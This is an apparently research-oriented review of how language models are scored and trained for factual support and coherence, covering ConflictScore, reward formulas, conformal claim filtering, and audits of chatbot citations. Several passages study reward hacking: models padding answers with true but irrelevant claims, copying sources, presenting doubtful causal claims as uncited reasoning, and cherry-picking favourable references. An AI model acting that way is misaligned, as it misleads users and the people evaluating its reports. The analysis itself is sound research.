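FActScore and similar tools treat a claim as supported if they find support anywhere in the reference material, so they can overlook a page that contradicts it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, compare each claim with every page separately and mark the page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. One of their two scores is the share of claims that have pages on both sides. The other is the average, over all claims, of

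contradicting pages / (supporting pages + contradicting pages)

Lower scores are better on both measures. In one example, a chatbot answers that everyone should get vaccinated. Two of its four sources support this, and two describe exceptions, such as people with severe allergies, so the claim scores 0.5 on the second measure. An answer that recommends vaccination but mentions the exceptions scores 0, because all four sources support part of it and partial support counts.

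Both scores treat every page as equally reliable and independent. If nine reprints of one article support a claim and one original investigation contradicts it, the second score is 0.1, which makes the dissent look minor. Counting the reprints as one source would raise it to 0.5. The first score also misses a claim that every page contradicts, since there is no support to conflict with.

Following this procedure, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts in a test of 2,293 examples and wrongly reported a conflict in about 2% of the examples that had none. Over half of the examples came from datasets in which researchers or their software had altered passages to create contradictions, and these are probably clearer than most real disagreements.

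Liu and colleagues also asked three models to write short reports on 100 controversial subjects from conflicting pages. Instructions to be cautious and acknowledge disagreement barely changed the scores. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share of claims that some pages supported and others contradicted was 51.3% without these instructions, 50.4% with them, and 50.2% with a more detailed version. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed version raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%.

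The score itself may be part of the problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that if a report states that one institute found a benefit and another found none, the software may split the sentence into two claims, each contradicted by some pages. CSEG requires this kind of attribution, so a developer who used ConflictScore as a reward could train a model to avoid it.

The scores were more useful as feedback. Four models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, using ten Google results. Each was then told which claims in its answer had conflicting evidence and answered again. In a control condition, the models were told to attend to the evidence but were given no conflict scores.

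| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1 mini | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 84.85% | 84.21% | 82.60% | 80.87% |
| Told to consider the evidence | 86.78% | 84.47% | 83.87% | 82.33% |
| Given conflict feedback | 88.96% | 85.24% | 85.03% | 83.16% |

The feedback added 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points beyond the control, but it sometimes did harm. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. After the feedback, it changed its answer because four authoritative-looking pages said chewing it was also illegal. Checking whether those pages shared a source might have prevented the mistake.

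Liu and colleagues found almost no benefit from rating the sources in a preliminary test, although ratings should help in such cases. They had gpt-oss-20b assess how trustworthy each page was before it answered again. Its accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, about one more correct answer in every 600 questions, which could easily be chance. Choosing pages by authority helped far more in AuthorityBench, where Yao and colleagues had deliberately included low-ranking sites. The pages gpt-oss-20b rated were ordinary top results from Google. Source ratings probably matter less when a search engine has already removed most of the bad pages.

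## Weighing factual accuracy against coherence in the reward

Coherence is how well the parts of an answer fit together and how easily a reader can follow it. An answer can cite reliable, independent pages for every claim and still be hard to follow. Training may produce less coherent answers if the developer rewards only how well sources support the claims. Rewarding only coherence may lead to answers that read smoothly but give little evidence.

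### How support and coherence pull apart

Suppose someone asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer, and a model writes four sentences:

1. Both spoons are at room temperature.
2. Metal conducts heat much better than wood.
3. The metal spoon therefore draws heat out of your fingers faster.
4. Your skin senses its own temperature, so this faster loss feels like cold.

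The model has found supporting passages for every sentence except sentence 3. Deleting that sentence raises citation recall from 75% to 100%, but it removes the step that answers the question, and "this faster loss" in sentence 4 no longer refers to anything. Sentences that connect facts often lack a source because the facts come from different pages and nobody has combined them in the same way before.

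A sentence that connects two facts smoothly can also be false. If one page reports that the village mill flooded in 1961 and another that it closed in 1962, "the flood forced the mill to close" reads better than two separate statements. But neither page gives the flood as the cause, and the mill may have closed because its owner retired.

Nakano and colleagues gave WebGPT's labelers a rough order of priorities for such cases, from most to least important: whether an answer contained unsupported information; whether it answered the core question; whether it offered other helpful information; how coherent it was and whether it had citation errors; and how much irrelevant information it included. Irrelevant information could move up the list in extreme cases. Coherence came fourth, but labelers could use their own judgment, so a very confusing answer could still lose to a clear one with a small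 unsupported detail.

Toward the end of the project, labelers had to rate unsupported information and coherence separately in every comparison. The reward model still learned only from the overall rating, so it learned the labelers' average trade-off between the two, which could differ from the written order of priorities. A developer who collects both ratings could at least estimate that trade-off by checking how often labelers preferred the more coherent answer when it had more unsupported information.

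### What the measurements show

The best-known evidence of a conflict comes from the 2023 audit of four search engines by Liu and colleagues. On a scale of 1 to 5, raters gave the answers an average of 4.48 for fluency and 4.50 for usefulness, even though the citations fully supported only about half of the statements.

| System | Citation precision | Fluency | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
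| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.43 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.59 | 4.62 |

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived usefulness. They don't say what data they used to compute it, but it probably rests on only four data points, because the four pairs of averages in the table reproduce it. The averages also reproduce the reported correlation of −0.84 between precision and fluency. If precision and usefulness were unrelated, four systems would still produce a correlation as strong as −0.96, positive or negative, about 5% of the time. The correlation between recall and usefulness was −0.53, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong among four systems nearly half the time.

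A correlation between systems also doesn't show that, within a single system, better-cited answers are less useful. The raters judged usefulness before they saw any citations, so they could not take into account how well the citations supported the answers.

The audit suggests how a conflict can arise. Bing Chat copied more from its sources than the other systems did, and a source nearly always supports text copied from it. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat repeated two statements about biological evolution. Both citations were correct, but the statements didn't answer the question. YouChat's answer did discuss society, but it had no citations. Liu and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to this kind of copying and believe that a system could be fluent, useful and well cited at once.

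More recent results show a similar pattern in models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two such models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions that call for long answers. They measured factual precision (the share of checkable claims that web search results supported) and had GPT-4o choose the answer that better followed the user's request.

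| Reasoning model | Precision of its counterpart | Its own precision | How often GPT-4o preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 51.4% | 38.3% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 55.0% |

In both cases the judge preferred the model that made more unsupported claims. This is a reason not to use such a judge's overall preference as the only reward. But that preference doesn't directly measure coherence, because the judge may have preferred the answers for their detail or relevance. Both models are also old now.

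### Why a well-told answer seems better supported

People may also mistake coherence for evidence. In "Explanation-Based Decision Making" (1988), the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie gave mock jurors the same evidence from a murder trial but varied its order. They arranged each side's evidence either as a story that followed the order of events or in the order the witnesses had testified. The table shows how many participants chose a guilty verdict.

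| | Defense evidence as a story | Defense evidence by witness |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution evidence as a story | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution evidence by witness | 31% | 63% |

When both sides used the same order, which order they used made little difference. When only one side had a story, that side gained a large advantage. A labeler comparing two answers is in a similar position when one answer connects its facts and the other only lists them. Having cited passages to check could weaken the effect, but jurors also have the evidence and are still influenced by the story.

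Extra detail can make an account more convincing while making it less likely to be true. The probability that two statements are both true can never exceed the probability that one of them is:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In "Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning" (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told participants about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

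Critics reply that some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. This explanation doesn't fit another experiment, in which separate groups of professional forecasters each judged one scenario. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave a higher estimate for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

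The same thing can happen with an answer that explains each step. If it makes five claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%. But the links between the claims may make a labeler more confident in the whole answer.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made the error much less often when asked how many out of 100 people fit each description. Counting seems to help, which is a reason to have labelers mark the support for each claim before they judge the whole answer. WebGPT's labelers worked in this order, but they could usually skip marking individual claims.

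### Three ways to combine the scores

A developer who scores support and coherence separately needs a rule to combine the scores into a single reward or ranking. For example, the rule may have to compare two answers to the same question: answer A, which has support for 80% of its claims and a coherence score of 0.9, and answer B, which has support for all its claims and a coherence score of 0.5.

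| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: 0.7 × support + 0.3 × coherence | 0.83 | 0.85 | B |
| Weighted sum: 0.6 × support + 0.4 × coherence | 0.84 | 0.80 | A |
| Strict priority: more support wins, and coherence breaks ties | 80% support | 100% support | B |
| Threshold: at least 80% support, then more coherence wins | passes, 0.9 | passes, 0.5 | A |

**Weighted sums** let a gain on one criterion make up for a loss on the other. If w is the weight on support and 1 − w the weight on coherence, A and B tie when B's lead on support is worth exactly as much as A's lead on coherence:

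0.2w = 0.4(1 − w)

This gives w = 2/3, so any higher weight on support selects B and any lower one selects A.

The tie point depends on how the judge uses the coherence scale. A more lenient judge might give B 0.7 instead of 0.5. B would then win even with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, though neither answer had changed. Some training methods compare several answers to the same question and reinforce those with above-average rewards. If all the answers are equally coherent, coherence has no effect on training, whatever its weight. A weight alone therefore shows little about how much a criterion matters in practice.

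**Strict priority** never trades support for coherence. It suits cases where an unsupported claim would be dangerous, but it makes tiny differences in support decisive, including those caused by checking errors. Suppose two answers each make ten supported claims, and an automatic checker wrongly rejects each claim 10% of the time. The two answers will get different support scores about 69% of the time, and in those cases the winner is determined by chance, regardless of coherence. A 10% error rate is optimistic, since the checker that Malaviya and colleagues tested missed most of the support that experts recognized.

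A weighted sum with a large enough weight on support gives the same results as strict priority for support. If every answer has ten claims, different support scores are at least 0.1 apart, so weighting support more than ten times as heavily as coherence is enough.

Thresholds ignore small differences in support as long as both answers pass. Answer A only just passes at 80%, and a cutoff of 81% would reverse the choice. The rule also gives a model no incentive to improve once it passes. It needs a separate rule for answers that fail, because otherwise the model can't learn from a question where all its attempts fail.

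None of these rules depends on which claims lack support. The unsupported 20% of answer A might be a film's release date or advice to give honey to a baby. A sensible combination would require support for every claim that could cause serious harm and use a weighted sum for the rest. Developers would need to test the weights on pairs of answers that people had already compared, because the numbers have no fixed meaning.

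### Rewards for correctness and citations

Researchers who train models to cite have mostly used weighted sums, often without a term for coherence. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained a small model, LLaMA-2-7B, on questions from the ALCE benchmark. The reward adds or subtracts 0.2 for each of the following:

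- a key piece of the correct answer, depending on whether the response includes it
- a sentence, depending on whether its cited passages together support it
- a citation, depending on whether it helps to support its sentence

Suppose a response includes both expected facts in three supported sentences, with five citations, one of which is irrelevant. It earns 0.4 for the facts, 0.6 for the sentences and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the citations, or 1.6 in total. The three kinds of judgment have equal weights, but the facts contribute the least here because there are only two of them. Another supported sentence with one good citation would add 0.4 even if it told the reader nothing useful. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More (2025)* avoids this incentive to pad. Its reward is the correctness of the final answer plus the average factuality of the reasoning steps, and an extra step raises that average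 only if it scores above it.

Huang and colleagues also trained versions with only some of the rewards. The table gives percentages for two question sets, ASQA and ELI5. ASQA's questions have several valid interpretations.

| Rewards used | ASQA, correct facts included | ASQA, citation recall | ELI5, correct facts included | ELI5, citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.2 | 77.7 | 11.9 | 61.3 |
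| Correctness only | 41.3 | 49.5 | 13.6 | 41.1 |
| Citations only | 39.8 | 79.4 | 11.2 | 62.9 |

Leaving out the citation rewards lowered citation recall by 20 to 28 points and raised correctness by less than two points. Correctness and citation quality conflicted more on QAMPARI, whose answers are lists. Its score for including correct items was 23.1 with the correctness reward alone, 17.5 with all three rewards and 12.6 with the citation rewards alone.

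These figures don't show whether the answers became harder to read. Huang and colleagues left an automatic fluency measure out of their main analysis because earlier work had found it unreliable. They did notice that the trained models copied more from the passages, and copying is apparently why Bing Chat had high precision and low usefulness ratings.

### Rewards for precision, detail and relevance

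Chen and colleagues designed their reward to stop a model from raising its precision by saying very little or by changing the subject. Their model answers from memory and cites nothing. An automatic checker based on VeriScore splits the answer into claims and compares them with search results. If the answer has T claims and F of them have support, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

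The first term is close to the answer's precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

In an answer with 20 claims, each supported claim adds 1/21 to the first term. With μ at 0.1, winning the comparison is worth about as much as having support for two more of those claims. The first term also slightly favors longer answers, because a single correct claim scores only 0.5, while ten correct claims out of ten score 0.91.

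Chen and colleagues tried several weights on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
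| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The models in the second and third rows of results scored very well on factual measures, but the judge chose their answers less often than the untrained model's. They had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney, wrote that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points. That is a good trade if GPT-4o's preferences resemble those of real users, but the researchers did not test this with people.

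An attempt to reproduce this work gave much weaker results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five published methods, including this one, and none reproduced in full. With Chen and colleagues' reward, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. However, they used a tenth of the published training steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so their result does not refute the original figures.

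Their criticism of the reward itself is more serious. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies this model wrote, and answers with more of them earned higher rewards, much as trivial claims inflate factuality scores. The relevance term was too small to offset this effect. The reward may not have caused these claims, since they were at least as common with the other methods that produced long answers, but it did not discourage them.

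Amatya and colleagues also used a filter to remove irrelevant claims before scoring. Precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied questions. Those drops are probably too large, because two human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals. Subtracting points for every claim the filter rejected would therefore often penalize relevant statements, possibly including the background that makes an explanation easy to follow.

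### Citation rewards for research agents

A research agent runs many searches before it writes an answer or a report. In 2026 several groups published rewards for training such agents that handle the trade-off between factual accuracy and coherence in quite different ways.

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for citations only when the final answer is correct. Its training questions require several linked facts, as in this invented example: "Which river flows through the birthplace of the engineer who designed the mill?" A model breaks the question into three checkpoints: who designed the mill, where that person was born, and which river flows through that town. The agent passes a checkpoint if it names the people and places involved, the pages it cites support the statement, and a chain of other supported statements connects that statement to the final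 answer.

The reward is

0.7 × C + 0.3 × C × S

C is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. S is the share of checkpoints the agent passed, divided by the best share among its attempts at the question. An agent that names the right town and river but never identifies the engineer passes one checkpoint out of three. If another attempt passed all three, its reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 however well the agent cited it.

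This gives correctness strict priority, since every correct answer gets at least 0.7. The rule works better here than in the example of A and B because correctness has only two values, so many attempts tie on it and the citations decide between them. Compared with training on correct answers alone, the combined reward raised accuracy on all four tests for both model sizes. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, the larger model's score rose from 18.9% to 24.8% with long contexts and from 16.0% to 17.9% with shorter ones.

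The required chain also preserves one part of coherence, because an agent can't earn full marks for isolated facts. But the method needs questions with a known short answer, so it can't be used as it stands for "Why does a metal spoon feel cold?" It also doesn't check whether the explanation is easy to read.

In the citation reward of *DEEPRUBRIC (2026)*, a judging model checks whether each uncited statement needs a source. An uncited factual statement scores 0 for citation recall, while an uncited transition, summary or reasoning step scores 1. The sentence about the spoon drawing heat from the fingers links facts, so it could stay uncited without a penalty.

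The exemption works only if the judge recognizes when a sentence that seems to just link facts also makes a claim of its own. "The flood forced the mill to close" connects two facts but adds a claim about the cause. If the judge treats it as reasoning, the sentence gets full marks for recall, and also for precision because it has no citation that could be irrelevant. A model might then learn to present doubtful claims as conclusions. To prevent this, the judge could test whether the conclusion follows from the cited statements before it.

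*O-Researcher (2026)* uses a weighted sum with 0.6 for report quality, 0.2 for tool use and 0.2 for format. A judging model scores quality on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. Factual support has no term of its own, and a judge that reads only the question and the report may reward confident errors. By contrast, CSEG, the reward that counts independent origins, applies its evidence checks in strict order but has no check for readability.

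### Filtering claims with a statistical guarantee

A developer can also let the model write freely and remove doubtful claims afterwards. In "Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees" (2024), Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto split an answer into claims and give each a confidence score, for example by checking how often the claim recurs when the model answers the question again. They then remove claims that score below a cutoff, which they set so that a stated proportion of the filtered answers contain no false claims. They choose the cutoff with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to limit the rate of future ones.

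The developer first collects a set of answers whose claims people have checked. For each answer, the developer records the confidence score of its most confident false claim, or 0 if it has none. A cutoff at that score would remove every false claim from the answer. Suppose nine answers give these scores, in order:

0, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

For n checked answers and an accepted failure rate of α, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With nine answers and a failure rate of 20%, the cutoff is the eighth score, 0.70. If the software keeps only claims that score above 0.70, at least 80% of new answers should contain no false claims.

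This is a stronger standard than having support for 80% of the claims, since a single false claim makes an answer fail. But the guarantee is an average over questions similar to the checked ones, so it may not hold for a new subject or a particularly hard question. An empty answer also counts as free of errors. Mohri and Hashimoto report that they could guarantee 80 to 90% correctness while keeping most of the original text.

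The filter can damage the explanation of the spoons just as deleting uncited sentences can. If the explanation's four sentences have confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.85, the filter removes only the third, and the fourth no longer makes sense.

Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues address this problem in "Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality" (2025). Their method builds a graph that shows which steps depend on which others. It keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps needed to establish it, and it sets the cutoff by checking whole chains of reasoning instead of separate claims. On mathematical problems, it reached 90% correctness by this stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. Mathematical steps usually depend on each other in a clear way, but such a graph may be harder to draw for an explanation of a historical event.

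In the spoons example, the fourth sentence depends on the third, so a filter that removed the third would also have to remove the fourth. The reader would learn that the spoons are at the same temperature and that metal conducts heat well, but not why one feels colder. Filtering can keep an argument from missing a middle step, but it can't supply the missing support. The system would have to search again for a passage about heat leaving the skin, or tell the user that this step is its own inference.

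## Which evidence trained systems choose

Rewards for support and coherence don't determine which pages a system cites. A model can back the same sentence with a medical journal or an advertisement, and it can cite three studies that support a claim while leaving out seven that don't. Companies seldom publish the rewards they use to train their commercial assistants, so researchers have studied the assistants' citations instead.

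### An audit of four assistants

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat in the second half of 2025 on 100 claims taken from published fact-checks. There were 20 claims each on health, climate change, US politics, the Russia-Ukraine war and local issues. Each assistant received six versions of every claim through its ordinary website, with web search on. Three versions came from a user who wanted to check the claim and three from a user who believed it.

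The researchers judged the cited sites mainly by their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. They also counted government sites and research publications as credible and social media as mixed, and they left out unrated sites. A language model then checked whether the cited pages supported each factual statement.

| Assistant | Sources per answer | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Answers citing disinformation | Statements supported |
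|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74% |

Perplexity did best on every measure of quality. Part of its advantage comes from citing fewer pages, since an assistant that cites 20 pages has more chances to include a bad one than an assistant that cites six. Non-credible sources were rare in answers about health (at most 1.3% for any assistant) and more common in answers about the war (4.6% for GPT-4o) and climate change (3.4% for GPT-5). But when Qwen Chat cited at least one non-credible page, such pages supported about 60% of the statements in its answer.

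GPT-5 switched to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 answers. Its share of credible sources was 86% in those answers and 70% in the rest. The extra reasoning may have helped it choose better pages. But GPT-5 itself selected when to use the mode, so the claims that triggered it may have had better sources available.

These figures probably overstate how well the assistants choose sources. Every claim came from a published fact-check, so a reliable page about it already existed, and between 16% and 35% of each assistant's citations went to fact-checking sites. Many ordinary questions have no such page. The scoring rule for government sites is also generous, because it could count a government's statements about its own war as credible. Qwen Chat cited the most unrated sites, so its 80% figure leaves out more of its sources than the other assistants' figures do.

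### Citation rates and accuracy on news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked whether chatbots that cite more often are also right more often. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they generated multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News articles in six languages, 2,100 in all, and told six chatbots with web search to answer them and cite their sources. They recorded which sites each chatbot cited but did not rate the sites' quality.

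| Chatbot | Answers with a citation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.31, with a p-value of 0.54. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong more than half the time. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that citation frequency does not predict accuracy. But with only six chatbots, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual test of significance, so the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The study also compares chatbots with one another, so it doesn't show whether a given chatbot's cited answers are better than its uncited ones.

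In 39% of the 1,497 wrong answers the study analyzed, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 33%, it had found a page on the right subject but with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant mariners as 7%, but English-language pages gave 10 to 12%, and chatbots answered from those pages. A citation can fully support an answer like this even though the answer is wrong for the question the user asked.

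All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79%, against 89 to 91% in the other languages. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site for Hindi questions. Poor indexing of Hindi pages may explain this better than any preference for English. The Hindi questions also included more local news, which the chatbots found harder in every language.

Legal restrictions affect the choice of sources too. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude almost never did. The BBC blocks many AI companies' crawlers, so models from companies that respect the block will cite the BBC less, however reliable those companies consider it.

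### How journalists rated the sourcing

Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The BBC led the study for the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. The journalists rated sourcing by whether attributions were missing, misleading or incorrect. An answer that cited an excellent newspaper could therefore fail if the newspaper had not reported the claim attributed to it.

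According to the EBU (2025), 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems. The EBU and BBC report a sourcing failure rate of 72% for Gemini and below 25% for every other assistant, so Gemini accounts for much of the overall sourcing figure. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with a significant problem fell to 37%, from 51% in an earlier round.

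A Polish group repeated the study and presented its results in January 2026. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) describes them as similar to those from other countries. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures. By then, 10% of respondents to a large international survey used chatbots for news.

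Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes a smaller test of the links chatbots provide. Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's five main Quebec news stories. Of the 839 web addresses they gave him, only 311 (37%) led to an article. The chatbot's summary matched the article in 142 cases. This is limited evidence because one person judged one province's news, though checking whether a link leads to an article takes little judgment.

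### The incentive to cherry-pick

All these audits check the pages a system cited, so they can't easily detect relevant pages it left out. Nakano and colleagues warned of this problem with WebGPT. Their labelers saw only the references that came with each answer, so training rewarded convincing references even if they gave an unfair picture of the evidence.

This can happen without anything like an intention to deceive. If labelers prefer persuasive quotations, answers that contain them score higher, and selecting the highest-scoring of 64 answers favors whichever one happens to contain the most persuasive quotations.

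Suppose ten studies have tested a supplement, and three report a benefit. A model answers that the supplement works and cites those three. Every citation is genuine and supports its statement, so citation recall and precision are both 100%. To work out how much the judge should believe this answer, suppose also that before the studies there was a 50% chance that the supplement works, and that each study has an 80% chance of reporting a benefit if it works and a 20% chance if it doesn't.

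| What the judge knows | Chance that the supplement works |
|---|---|
| Three randomly chosen studies all report a benefit | 98% |
| The model looked through ten studies for three that report a benefit, and found them | 76% |
| Three of the ten studies report a benefit and seven do not | 0.4% |

Each randomly chosen favorable study multiplies the odds that the supplement works by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so three multiply them by 64. But a model that searches ten studies for three favorable ones will find them about 32% of the time even if the supplement is useless, and almost always if it works, so finding them multiplies the odds by only about 3. Once the judge sees that the other seven studies are unfavorable, the odds fall to 1 to 256.

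If there were 50 studies, the model could nearly always find three favorable ones whether or not the supplement worked, and the judge would learn almost nothing from its citations. A more thorough search therefore makes selected evidence less informative. This fits Nakano and colleagues' expectation that the problem will get worse with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions.

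### How the question affects the evidence

Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of cherry-picking in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. To study this, they wrote a skeptical, a neutral, and an affirming question about each of ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions. For the moon landing, the skeptical question was "Could the moon landing really be fake?", the neutral one was about when the landing happened, and the affirming one was about why the government faked it. Three versions of WebGPT answered all 60 questions.

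The researchers marked an answer inaccurate if they couldn't easily verify more than about a quarter of its central or specific claims. Affirming questions tended to get inaccurate answers more often, but the researchers call this result only suggestive because they had just 20 questions of each kind. The wording had no clear effect on whether an answer endorsed or rejected the belief. All three versions of WebGPT rejected false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and this tendency was stronger in the larger versions. The experiment supports the worry that affirming questions get less accurate answers, but it does not show that WebGPT searched for evidence to please the user.

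A model can also select unrepresentative evidence when the question is neutral. The team asked WebGPT "What does a wedding look like?" 64 times. Twenty answers contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. An American labeler might well not notice that other cultures were missing.

Results for newer systems are mixed. In the audit by Vykopal and colleagues, GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 1.8% for users who wanted to check a claim and 2.7% for users who believed it, but the margins of error overlap. The other three assistants showed even smaller differences. However, when Suzgun and colleagues added subtle false premises to their news questions, chatbots' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false premises 64% of the time. The results may differ because the believers in the Vykopal audit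 asked about well-known falsehoods that fact-checkers had already debunked, while no fact-check exists for a wrong detail in a question about today's news.

### Whether citations sway judges

Cherry-picking helps a model only if judges respond to the references they see, and they may respond even to the mere presence of references. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 12,000 votes from people comparing pairs of answers from models with web search. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, and this held even for citations that did not support the claims they accompanied. The users had chosen their own questions, and answers with many citations may have differed in other ways, so the votes don't prove that the citations caused the preference. But a reward model trained on such votes would learn the association whatever its cause, and could then reward a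 model for adding irrelevant links.

Readers' habits give little protection against answers that misreport their sources. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, Reeves (2026) describes a survey which found that people's trust in AI answers depends on the news brands cited. If so, naming a respected newspaper could raise trust in an answer that misreports it.

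Models often serve as judges in training, so how they react to citations matters as well. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built a benchmark of 220,564 prompts on general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in all four combinations, and also presented each claim without a citation. Seven models responded, and another model, given the correct answers, judged whether each response was false. The table gives the share of false responses to true claims, and how a fabricated citation affected errors on false claims.

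| Model | True claims, no citation | True claims, fabricated citation | Errors on false claims, with fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | Fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | Little change |

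The results don't fit well with deference to authority, which is how Khurana and colleagues interpret them. A model that deferred to citations would accept more claims, both true and false, so it would make more errors on false claims and fewer on true ones. None of the seven models did this. Llama, GPT and Claude became more likely to reject both true and false claims, which looks more like suspicion. The prestige of the journal named in a fabricated citation also made almost no difference.

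Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. A prompt such as "According to Smith (2010), water boils at 100 °C" makes a claim about Smith as well as about water. If Smith never wrote this, a model could fairly object, and the judging model could not check whether a source existed. The problem is worst in general knowledge, where error rates for true claims with fabricated citations reached 77% and the "real" citations came from unrelated papers on science, law and medicine.

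The paper also states that every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations, but its figures contradict this for Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek. Gemma 3 4B gave false responses to 42% of false claims with no citation, and DeepSeek to 19%.

In the experiment, an irrelevant citation could change a model's verdict on a claim in either direction. The wording of the citation mattered, and opening with "According to" was among the two most disruptive formats for five of the seven models. The models responded to claims rather than choosing between answers, so the experiment doesn't directly measure bias in a reward. A developer could test a judge in the same way, by adding, removing and swapping the citations on a set of answers and checking whether its scores change when the support for the answers hasn't.

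### Passages cited and passages used

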